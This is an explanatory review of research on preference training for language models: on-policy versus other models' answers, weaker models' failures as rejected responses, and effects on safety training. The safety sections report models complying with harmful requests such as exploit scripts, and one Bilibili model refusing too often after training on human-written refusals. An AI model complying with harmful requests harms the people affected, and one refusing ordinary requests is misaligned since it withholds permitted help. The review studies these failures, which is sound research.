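Picking the best of several smaller models inflates the scores in the last column, but bad examples from every smaller model that Cai and colleagues tried worked better than either version of the student's own failures. For the three smaller students, using those failures gave worse results than using no bad examples.

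Training the 14-billion-parameter student on its own failures after SFT hurt its consistency more than its ability. It solved 58.2% of problems in an average attempt, but it solved 73.7% in at least one of four attempts, compared with 72.7% after more SFT. When it always took the most likely next token, it solved 63.3%, compared with 62.5% after more SFT.

For the 14-billion-parameter student, the researchers then took a growing share of the rejected responses from Llama 3.2 1B and the rest from the student before SFT.

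| Share written by Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 59.73% | 61.58% | 62.04% | 62.67% | 63.28% |

These results don't necessarily contradict Pan and colleagues' view that rejected responses matter little, because Pan and colleagues varied how good the rejected responses were, while Cai and colleagues varied the writer and required every response to be wrong. The results are also consistent with the theorem in which DPO reduces to SFT. That theorem requires fresh, unfiltered samples from the current policy, whose effects cancel out on average. Cai and colleagues used a fixed set that contained only failures, so there is no reason to expect the downward pushes on their probability to cancel out.

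### What made the smaller models' failures useful?

Each failure may have taught the student to avoid a specific mistake on a specific problem. Cai and colleagues tested this by removing information from the rejected responses in stages. They moved failures to different problems, then also shuffled the words and symbols within each program, and finally replaced the programs with gibberish of the same length.

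| Rejected responses | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (more SFT) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Shuffled code from other problems | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Failures from other problems | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Failures from the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as the bad answer noticeably helped only the smallest student. Shuffled code beat gibberish by 0.5 to 0.7 points at all four sizes, even though it could not run and was unrelated to the problem. Part of the benefit therefore came from general features of a weaker model's code rather than from particular errors. Matching failures to their problems added about a point for the largest student and nothing for the smallest.

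Cai and colleagues also measured how likely each source's rejected responses were under the student's reference model. At every size, the more likely these responses were, the worse the trained student did. However, each comparison covers only five to eight sources, and the sources differ in other ways too.

They therefore ran a more controlled test with the 14-billion-parameter student. Each source wrote eight responses to every problem, and the researchers selected either less likely or more likely ones, matched on the fraction of tests passed and closely matched on length. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the source, the student scored 63.14% with the less likely failures and 61.88% with the more likely ones. The less likely failures also did better with every other source. Low likelihood isn't enough by itself, though, because gibberish is very unlikely and barely helped.

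A near miss shares most of its content with the correct answer, which may explain why likely failures help less. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one on the point that matters. A program that returns the largest number but never anything below zero is right for most lists, so lowering its probability may also weaken the correct idea in it. Similarly, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

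This appears to conflict with the finding in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that well-reasoned but wrong solutions make the best bad examples. Both findings can be true, because a solution can look plausible to a reader even if the student would rarely write it. Neither paper tests plausibility and likelihood separately.

The advantage of smaller models was less consistent in mathematics. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 83.2% when trained with failures from Qwen 2.5 3B and 81.3% with its own failures from before SFT. The 72-billion-parameter student scored 91.8% with its own failures and between 91.5% and 92.7% with those of smaller models. Even where the scores are equal, using a smaller model saves computation. For the programming data, Cai and colleagues estimate that generating the rejected responses with a smaller model took between 0.9% and 50.1% of the computation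 that the student would have needed to generate its own.

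## Is it better to train on a model's own answers, other models' answers, or both?

In the most direct comparison, an equal mix of a model's own answers and other models' answers worked best, though its lead was small for one of the two models. The two sources gave similar overall results when used separately. Which single source is better depends partly on how good the model already is. In another set of experiments, a capable model gained most from its own answers, while weaker models first needed answers from others.

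### Changing only the writers

Li and Khashabi used DPO in every run and varied the source of both answers in each pair. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training, and the SFT version of Tülu 3, which had not. The other models' answers came from UltraFeedback's pool, with two for each of 60,000 prompts. For the on-policy data, the starting model wrote several answers to each of the same prompts. The same reward model scored all the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became the chosen and rejected responses. Every run used the same number of pairs.

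For Llama, the better source depended on the task. On AlpacaEval 2, training on its own answers gave a win rate 5.72 points higher than training on the pool's in maths and 7.02 points higher in coding, but 2.85 points lower in creative writing and 3.29 points lower in personal recommendations. The advantage in maths and coding did not grow with answer length, so longer answers don't explain it.

The results for creative writing and recommendations are weak evidence for the pool. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts fall into 16 categories, averaging about 50 each, so a gap of three points could come from one or two answers. Gaps this small also fit the prediction Li and Khashabi made before the experiment, that the source would hardly matter for open-ended tasks.

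They also trained on SimpleMix, which takes half its data from each source, and repeated the comparison with HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's answers come from Nvidia's models, a Mixtral model and human annotators. The table shows overall win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

| Training data | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
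| None | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| Other writers' answers | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| The model's own answers | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 17.75 | 27.79 | 27.11 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 18.19 | 27.91 | 27.15 |
| SimpleMix | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

SimpleMix is ordinary DPO on a combined dataset, yet it beat both HyPO and DPO-Mix-P. HyPO, from Song and colleagues, combines DPO with a KL penalty. DPO-Mix-P draws answers from blends of the current policy and the starting model.

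With UltraFeedback, the mixture beat the better single source by 5.5 points for Tülu but only 1.5 for Llama. The mixture also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and common sense. On those, it improved on the starting model by 1.4 points for Tülu and 2.2 for Llama, compared with 0.3 and 1.2 for the best single source.

Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points from training on both sources instead of one. That figure matches only the four comparisons that use Tülu. The four with Llama average 3.0 points, and all eight average 4.5. Their reported lead of 3.05 points over HyPO and DPO-Mix-P also matches only the Tülu results, and the lead with Llama is 1.8 points. They used the same learning rate and beta in every run and acknowledge that other settings might change the results.

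### What does the mixture add?

When Li and Khashabi varied the proportions of a model's own answers and other models' answers but kept the total amount of data constant, an even split worked best for both models. One possible reason is that answers from a pool of models cover more approaches. A single model's answers to the same prompt often begin in the same way, so the chosen and rejected responses may differ in only a few respects.

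To test whether variety alone would help, they made Llama's own answers more diverse. In some runs they raised the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. In another, they showed the model its earlier answers and asked for a different one. The last column shows the reward model's average score for the answers in each training set, where higher is better.

| Training answers | AlpacaEval 2 | Average reward |
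|---|---|---|
| Own, temperature 1 | 26.94 | −9.44 |
| Own, temperature 2 | 26.77 | −10.56 |
| Own, temperature 3 | 26.18 | −10.77 |
| Own, with requests for a different answer | 21.41 | −10.75 |
| SimpleMix | 29.41 | −3.39 |

None of these methods helped, and asking for different answers left the model worse than before training. The more varied answers were also poorer, so variety is not useful when it lowers quality. But the mixture's answers scored much higher than any set of Llama's own answers, so the mixture's advantage might come as much from better answers as from more varied ones.

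The filtering experiments also suggest that quality matters. Li and Khashabi trained Llama on between 10% and 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs, selected by the combined quality of the two answers, how likely the model was to write them, the gap in quality between them, or how different they were. Selecting for combined quality worked best at every size except 50%. Mixing the best 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal amount of the model's own data also improved on the unfiltered mixture.

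### When is a model ready to learn from itself?

Sun, Li and colleagues (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, 2025) tested whether the best source of answers changes as a model improves. They gave each model two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback's answers or the model's own in each round. The same small judge model labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

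| Answers in round one, then round two | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B after SFT | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Pool | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Pool, then pool | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Pool, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then pool | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 did best with its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr gained more from the pool in the first round, after which its own answers became much more useful. Training Zephyr on the pool and then on its own answers gave a win rate 11 points higher than the reverse order. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, barely improved with any combination.

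Sun and colleagues propose a test that developers can run before training. For each prompt, a judge compares two of the model's answers with two from the existing dataset, and the developer trains on whichever source wins more often. The model's own answers won 62% of the comparisons for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after it was trained on the pool. Across five models (these three, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B) and different stages of training, the test picked the source that gave the better result in 14 of 15 cases.

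Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of having many writers from the effect of the model writing its own answers. They trained Zephyr on answers from Llama 3 alone, which were better on average than the pool's but less varied. In the first round, Llama 3's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own answers and 12.7 for the pool's. Once Zephyr had trained on the pool, a further round on the pool helped least, adding 3.0 points, while Llama 3's answers added 8.6 and Zephyr's own added 12.5.

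Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs variety early on and quality later. The first round supports the view that a pool of models offers something a single outside model doesn't, although the experiment covered only one policy and one pool. In the second round, Zephyr's own answers helped more than Llama 3's even though Llama 3 was still the stronger model, so quality alone can't explain the results.

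The size of the benefit from a model's own answers is uncertain. Llama 3's own answers improved it three times as much as the pool's answers did, but in Li and Khashabi's experiment with Llama 3.1, the model's own answers did slightly worse overall than the pool's. The two studies used different versions of the model and different judges, and neither tested which difference caused the disagreement.

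### Correcting the model's own mistakes

A model's own answers show which mistakes it makes and how often. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital 50% of the time, Sydney 40% and Melbourne 10%. When it answers twice and a judge picks a correct answer over a wrong one, the rejected answer will be Sydney four times out of five, so most of the training targets the model's most common mistake.

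A dataset of other models' answers might instead contain a pair with Canberra as the preferred answer and Auckland as the rejected one, even though this model never answers Auckland. DPO can reduce its loss on that pair by making Auckland even less likely, while the probability of Sydney stays near 40%.

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports this problem in models that describe images. These models sometimes hallucinate things that aren't in the image. In the paper's example, the hallucinated words were still the model's most likely choice after DPO on other writers' answers, but not after DPO on its own answers.

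Some rejected responses may still be better taken from other models. In Cai and colleagues' programming experiments, smaller models' failures worked better as rejected responses than those of the model being trained. But GPT-4o wrote all the chosen responses, so no pair contrasted the trained model's failure with its own success.

Training on a model's own answers has two limits. If the model almost never writes a good answer, there is usually none to choose, which may be why Phi-2 got worse after a round of training on its own answers. The judge is also the only source of new information, whereas a stronger model's answers can contain facts and methods that the model being trained lacks.

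Training with a weak judge can therefore make a model much worse. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests online DPO with judges of varying quality. When the judge was a weak reward model, some policies beat their starting model in more than 70% of comparisons by that judge's verdicts, but lost over ten points of average accuracy on standard benchmarks. A developer who looked only at the win rate would have missed the decline.

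Oh and colleagues also tested whether picking the most informative prompts and pairs from the policy's answers helps. Win rates were about the same as with random picking, and each round took about 20 times as long. The selection prevented some severe losses of ability in Gemma 2B, but this benefit was much smaller in the other two small models they tested.

### Can DPO learn an answer the model would almost never write?

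Some researchers make the stronger claim that DPO cannot learn from a chosen response if the reference model assigns it an extremely low probability. If this were true, answers from other writers would often be useless. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, base the claim on the chosen response's implicit reward, which depends on the fraction πθ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x). They argue that as the reference model's probability approaches zero, the fraction and the reward both grow without limit, so the weight on the pair falls to zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

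At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so they give any answer the same probability. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1 and the weight is 0.5, whether the answer's probability is 0.1 or 10⁻⁶⁰. It is a mistake to shrink the denominator while keeping the numerator fixed, because both are equally small for an unlikely answer.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) make a more careful version of the argument in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. They accept that the weight starts at 0.5 but expect it to collapse before the chosen response is likely enough for the policy to generate it.

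DPO can nearly stop learning from a pair while the policy is still very unlikely to write the chosen response. For example, a chosen response might have 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. If beta is 0.1 and the rejected response's probability stays the same, the weight DPO gives the pair falls to 0.01 once the chosen response is about 10²⁰ times as likely as it was. This only requires raising each token's probability from 0.5 to 0.63. The probability of the whole response rises from about 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰, so the policy will still almost certainly never write it word for word.

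A policy doesn't need to reproduce its training examples exactly, as long as training on each pair changes its behaviour more generally. Almost any specific long answer is improbable, including one the model has just written. Both papers define an answer as on-policy if the reference model's probability for it is above some small threshold, so many of a model's own long answers could count as off-policy.

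Both papers also argue that the KL divergence would be infinite if the trained model gave any probability to an answer the reference model never gives. That is correct, but language models almost never give an answer exactly zero probability, and DPO has no separate KL penalty that could block the update.

Yang and colleagues' experiments show that DPO can learn from such answers, though not as well as it could. They used LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. GPT-4V corrected hallucinations in the model's answers with as few changes as possible. The training set of 4,800 examples also included reference answers from an existing dataset. The table shows how often the trained models hallucinated on the AMBER test.

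| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

DPO alone barely changed the average log-probability of 200 heavily corrected answers, as the argument predicts, but it still reduced the smaller model's hallucination rate by about a third. Some of that improvement may come from extra terms in this version of DPO, one of which trains the model to rely on the image.

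Running SFT before DPO roughly halved the remaining hallucinations, which supports Rafailov and colleagues' advice to start with SFT when another model wrote the data. But the smaller model also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images (47.9%, down from 51.6%), so it avoided some errors by saying less.

Zhang and colleagues' own results also contradict the strong claim. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with DPO on answers that people had corrected, 13 of its 14 scores improved and the other stayed the same. Their method, in which the model writes both answers, did better still on most scores. But it also shows altered images to the model and adds another loss term, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from using the model's own answers.

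### Combining existing datasets

Developers who want answers from many sources can start with public datasets. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five of them under one training setup. It starts from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both given the same SFT, and averages the results over 14 benchmarks. It also introduces UltraMix, a selection from all five datasets.

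| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO mix | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

TuluDPO, the preference data for Tülu 3, was the best of the existing datasets for both models. It includes some answers from Tülu's own SFT checkpoint, which are close to on-policy for the Llama model here but not for Qwen. Those answers can't be the only reason for its success, since it was also the best for Qwen. TuluDPO is also much larger than the other datasets.

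An average score can mislead by hiding gains and losses on individual tests. Training on the specialised code dataset raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but cut its score on a set of school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1.

A separate reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the preference labels in the four general datasets. Some of the disagreements may be reward model errors, and others involve two answers that are nearly the same. To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues kept pairs with clear prompts in which the chosen response scored fairly high and above the rejected one. They also removed duplicates, because TuluDPO overlaps with UltraFeedback.

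This left 170,000 pairs, which did only slightly better than TuluDPO for Llama and worse on coding and instruction-following, because the filters had removed too many useful examples of those skills. Adding back 17,000 pairs on maths and code and 3,000 on reasoning and requests for information produced the final dataset, UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues then trained six more models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

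The results show that training on a carefully filtered combination of datasets can work better than training on any one of them. They don't show that answers from more sources are better, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, judges and mix of subjects. None of the runs trained a model on answers it had written for the experiment.

### A recipe based on the model's own answers

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese models trained with DPO only on their own answers. After SFT, each model wrote four answers to every prompt. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The best answer became the chosen response and the worst the rejected one.

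The developers kept a pair only if the best answer scored at least 7 and led the worst by at least two points. They also discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't just learn to prefer a certain length. Safety prompts had a separate scale and thresholds. This left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Each model had its own dataset because answers from one would be off-policy for the other. The developers set beta to 0.5, well above the common 0.1.

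Licensing is another reason to use a model's own answers. Liu and colleagues avoid training data from GPT, Claude and Llama models because the terms of use might restrict what they can release. That would rule out UltraFeedback, which includes answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2.

The LLM-jp-4 models still learned a lot from another model, because gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the reasoning and final answers they imitated during SFT. They learned from another model first and from their own answers later, the same order that worked best for Zephyr, although Zephyr used DPO for the first step and LLM-jp-4 used SFT. gpt-oss-120b also judged LLM-jp-4's DPO answers, so some of the preferences may reward answers that resemble its own.

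## Do answers from many models make safety training worse?

They can, but the best evidence shows a modest effect. In a comparison using DPO, models trained on their own answers gave fewer harmful responses than models trained on answers from a pool of 11 models. The difference was large for two of the six models tested and very small for three. Training on pairs in which another writer's answer was always labelled better than the model's own gave much worse results. But no judge had compared the answers in those pairs, so wrong labels may be part of the cause.

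### Six models and seven sources of data

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues trained two models from each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on each model, using 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF. They then ran DPO on 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, varying only the answers and the labelling method.

- **Own answers:** The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.
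- **Pools:** The reward model picked from the answers of all six models, or from a pool of 11 that added GPT-4o and four larger open models.
- **SafeRLHF pairs:** Both answers and the human preference came from the original dataset.
- **Another writer over own:** The chosen response came from SafeRLHF's preferred answers, a larger open model or GPT-4o. The rejected response was always the model's own, and no judge compared the two.

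The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | Own answers | Pool of 11 | Pool of 6 | SafeRLHF pairs | SafeRLHF's chosen over own | Larger model over own | GPT-4o over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 25 | 39 | 22 | 51 | 47 | 53 |
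| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 30 | 26 | 27 | 64 | 50 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 31 | 33 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 25 | 56 | 62 | 52 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27 | 30 | 45 | 35 | 69 | 69 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 68 | 68 | 66 |
| Average | 14 | 22 | 28 | 26 | 57 | 55 | 54 |

Training on the model's own answers gave the lowest rate every time. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern with prompts from HH-RLHF.

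### Own answers against the pool

The cleanest comparison is between the model's own answers and the pool of 11, because a reward model labelled the pairs in both cases. The pool's rate was 15 points higher for Llama 2, 14 for Llama 3.1, 10 for Qwen2.5, and 2 or 3 for the other models.

With 100 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce gaps as large as those for the two Llama models. It could more easily produce the gap for Qwen2.5, and a gap of two or three points is only two or three answers. Still, all six gaps are in the same direction, which would happen about 3% of the time if the source made no difference and the six results were independent. GPT-4o's average scores also favour the model's own answers in all six cases, though by only 0.02 points on the five-point scale for Mistral v0.3.

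The number of writers alone doesn't explain the pattern. The pool of 11 gave lower rates than the pool of six for four of the models, by 12 to 15 points for three of them. The five extra writers were stronger models, so they may have improved the answers enough to outweigh any harm from mixing sources.

The results differ under a second measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. By this measure, the pool of 11 did as well as the model's own answers for Llama 3.1 and better for the other five models. For Mistral v0.3, 12% of answers were counted as harmful with the pool and 68% with the model's own answers.

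However, the phrase count is a poor guide to harm. When Mistral v0.1 was trained on SafeRLHF's pairs, 90% of its answers were harmful by the phrase count, but only 4% were by GPT-4o's judgement. Refusals can also differ in wording. In one printed example, a prompt asks for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. The Llama 2 model trained on the pool began its answer with "Sorry", while the one trained on its own answers called the request inappropriate for the platform. The pool may therefore have taught the models to use stock phrases more often without making them refuse more often.

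Two missing measurements limit the conclusion. Wang and colleagues don't report harmful-answer rates for the models before DPO, so we can't tell whether the pool made the models less safe or only improved their safety less. They also didn't test how often the models refused harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score in their table.

### Learning the author instead of the quality

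Wang and colleagues suggest that mixed pairs let a model learn which model wrote an answer instead of what makes it safe, much as Curci and colleagues suspected with strong-over-weak pairs. If GPT-4o writes all the chosen responses in tidy paragraphs, and the rejected ones, written by the model itself, often contain stray formatting, DPO can lower its loss by making stray formatting less likely. This doesn't teach the model to be safe, because instructions for a cyberattack can be as tidy as a refusal. If the same model writes both responses, they have most such features in common, so training has to rely on other differences.

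The loss curves are consistent with this. When GPT-4o's answers were preferred to the model's own, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. When both answers in each pair came from the model itself, the loss stayed fairly high and declined slowly. A pair's weight shrinks along with its loss, so most of the GPT-4o pairs had almost no influence on the rest of training.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier, a simple program that adds up weighted features, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Its scores for GPT-4o's answers and the model's own barely overlapped, but they overlapped much more when the model had written both responses. Across all the models and datasets, harmful answers were least common when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Wang and colleagues argue that very easy pairs teach superficial patterns, while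 very hard ones may have weak or inconsistent labels.

But easy separation doesn't show which features the classifier used. If every chosen response were a refusal and every rejected one were compliant, a classifier could separate them perfectly by detecting refusals, which is the distinction a developer would want the model to learn.

A model can also fit its training pairs perfectly and still not become safer when both answers in each pair have the same author. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, describes DPO on pairs the model had written itself. Training accuracy reached about 100%, but the model's freely written answers did not change. An earlier attempt with pairs from an existing dataset had also failed. The report attributes the failure to a small dataset and the model's strong tendency to comply. This result weakens the case that a rapid fall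 in loss means a model has learned to recognise authors.

Wang and colleagues tried to find the superficial clue by removing three possible clues from the pairs that used SafeRLHF's chosen answers as the preferred responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. The starting rate matches the one for Llama 2 in the main results.

| Change to the pairs | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
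| Match the average length of chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Remove stray formatting | 60% |
| Keep only pairs whose responses are equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

None of the controls made the model much safer, and with only 100 prompts, even the nine-point rise could be due to chance. Length, formatting and relevance are therefore unlikely to explain the effect on their own. Vocabulary, tone and many other habits could still identify the writer, so the controls neither confirm nor rule out the broader explanation.

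Wang and colleagues did not run a more direct test, in which a third model would rewrite both responses in the same style before training.

If the problem is pairing responses from different models, developers may still be able to use many models by taking both responses in each pair from the same one, as *FuseChat-3.0* does. Wang and colleagues did not include a dataset built this way.

### When the model's own answer is always the bad one

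The largest increases in harmful answers came from pairs that always rejected the model's own answer. In the main table, replacing SafeRLHF's rejected responses with the model's own raised the harmful-answer rate by 27 to 37 points for every model. Both sets of pairs used SafeRLHF's preferred answers as the chosen responses, so poor chosen responses can't explain this increase.

One possible explanation is that the two responses in an original SafeRLHF pair are probably more similar to each other than to an answer from Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, since both came from models based on Alpaca.

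Wrong labels are another possible explanation. All six models had already been through SFT on safety data, so some of their answers were probably refusals, but they were labelled as bad in these pairs. Duan and colleagues observed that even the preferred answers in safety datasets can be harmful. Some pairs may therefore have taught a model to prefer a harmful answer to its own refusal.

GPT-4o's answers are less likely to be harmful, but preferring them can still cause likelihood displacement when both responses are refusals.

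A reward model could have identified many of the wrong labels. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answer and the trained model's own, but their full table of safety results has no figures for it. Those figures would have shown how much of the damage came from labelling answers by which model wrote them.

*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) reports a success with the same combination of writers but more careful labels. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned from pairs in which Gemini had refused a harmful request and the Llama model had complied. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 32% to 73% on about 2,000 prompts aimed at a demographic group left out of the training data, and from 6% to 39% on a type of jailbreak that was also left out.

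The authorship clue was present in every pair, yet the model became safer on new kinds of prompts. A difference in authorship is therefore not enough to make safety training fail. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's own refusals would have worked better than Gemini's.

Razin and colleagues found the reverse of this pattern, with training on a model's own answers reducing refusals and training on human-labelled answers from varied models not doing so. Most of their pairs of the model's own answers contained two refusals. A model's own answers are probably more useful for safety training when they include both refusals and harmful answers, and a judge can tell them apart.

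### Is there a gain in general ability?

The results in *More is Less* don't support the abstract's claim that answers from several models improve general ability. Such an improvement would give developers a reason to accept some loss of safety. Wang and colleagues ran separate DPO training on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and averaged the scores on five tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. For all six models, training on the pool of 11 and training on the model's own answers gave the same average to two decimal places. The averages for any two sources differed by no more than 0.02 for any model.

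Scores on individual tests varied more. Training Mistral v0.3 to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own gave a TruthfulQA score of 0.50, compared with 0.39 for training on its own answers. However, its MMLU score was lower, at 0.37 compared with 0.43. These runs used different training prompts from the safety runs, so they don't show how safety training affected general ability.

### Refusals written by people

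Some developers prefer a model's own refusals to human-written ones. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how they built safety pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. They first tried pairs that preferred human-written refusals to the model's usual answers. They then used a system prompt, instructions placed before the conversation, to make the model write the refusals itself.

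Li and colleagues used the model's own refusals rather than human-written ones, which had high perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text's tokens lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.1, for example, the perplexity is 10. They report that training towards the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget things it had learned, and that using its own refusals avoided both problems. They give no figures for this comparison.

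The report's example suggests that what a refusal says may matter, as well as who wrote it. When someone asks how to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal apologises and offers to help with something else. The model's own refusal explains the harm that viruses do and suggests ways to protect a computer. The apology would fit almost any request, so it may teach the model to refuse in general. A person could also write a specific refusal, but the report doesn't describe a test of this.

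The failure also differs from the one in *More is Less*, where models trained to prefer other writers' answers complied with harmful requests too often. The Bilibili model refused too often.

### Evidence from supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no rejected responses, so a model can't lower the loss by recognising who wrote each response in a pair. If training on the model's own answers still works better than training on other models' answers, there must be another reason.

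Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, tested this with seven reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers told each model that certain prompts were harmful and that it should refuse them. The model also answered harmless prompts in its usual way. The researchers used a separate safety model to remove unsafe answers, then trained the model on the rest with SFT. The table compares the results with SafeChain, which uses answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and STAR-1, which uses 1,000 selected examples from a larger model. The score averages the rates of harmful answers on three tests and the rate of unnecessary refusals on a fourth, so lower is better.

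| Model | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2 | 45.3 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3 | 37.6 | 25.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.6 | 31.6 | 20.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.6 | 29.4 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 50.2 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 43.7 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 39.1 | 33.7 | 13.6 | 19.1 |

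The models' own answers gave the best safety score in six of seven cases, but the instruction to refuse was essential. Without it, training Qwen3 8B on its own filtered answers left its score at 21.3, slightly worse than before. This training run kept a prompt only if all five of the model's answers were safe, so it mostly taught the model to handle requests it already handled well. Duan and colleagues' D2O also depended on special instructions.

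Lee and colleagues also trained two models of similar size on each other's answers, giving both the same instruction to refuse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B's safety score improved by 14.3 points after training on Qwen3 1.7B's answers, compared with 8.0 points after training on its own. But exchanging answers damaged reasoning in both models. Qwen3 1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests after training on the DeepSeek model's answers, compared with about half a point after training on its own.

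A proof by Lee and colleagues helps to explain why. Among all policies that give only safe answers, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model keeps that model's safe answers in their original proportions. If 30% of the original model's answers to a prompt were safe, this divergence would be −log 0.3, or about 1.2. Imitating another writer's safe answers adds the divergence between those answers and the model's own safe answers. The proof concerns how much the model has to change and doesn't guarantee that it will become safer.

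The measured perplexities fit this account. For Qwen3 1.7B, its own training answers had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.14.

Other work finds that outside answers can damage reasoning. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) had a model write fresh answers throughout training while a frozen copy, given extra safety instructions, guided its choice of each token. With matched data, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than learning from another model or from a fixed set of the model's own answers. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that removing a model's own answers from its SFT data made it overfit to outside safety patterns and reason less well.

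### Safety after delta learning

Strong-over-weak pairs also test the authorship explanation, because which model wrote an answer always determines its label. Geng and colleagues used such pairs to match the general performance of the Tülu 3 recipe. They also ran six safety tests, three on refusing unsafe requests and three on resisting jailbreaks. Higher scores are better.

| Preference data for Tülu 3 8B | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks | Average |
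|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 |

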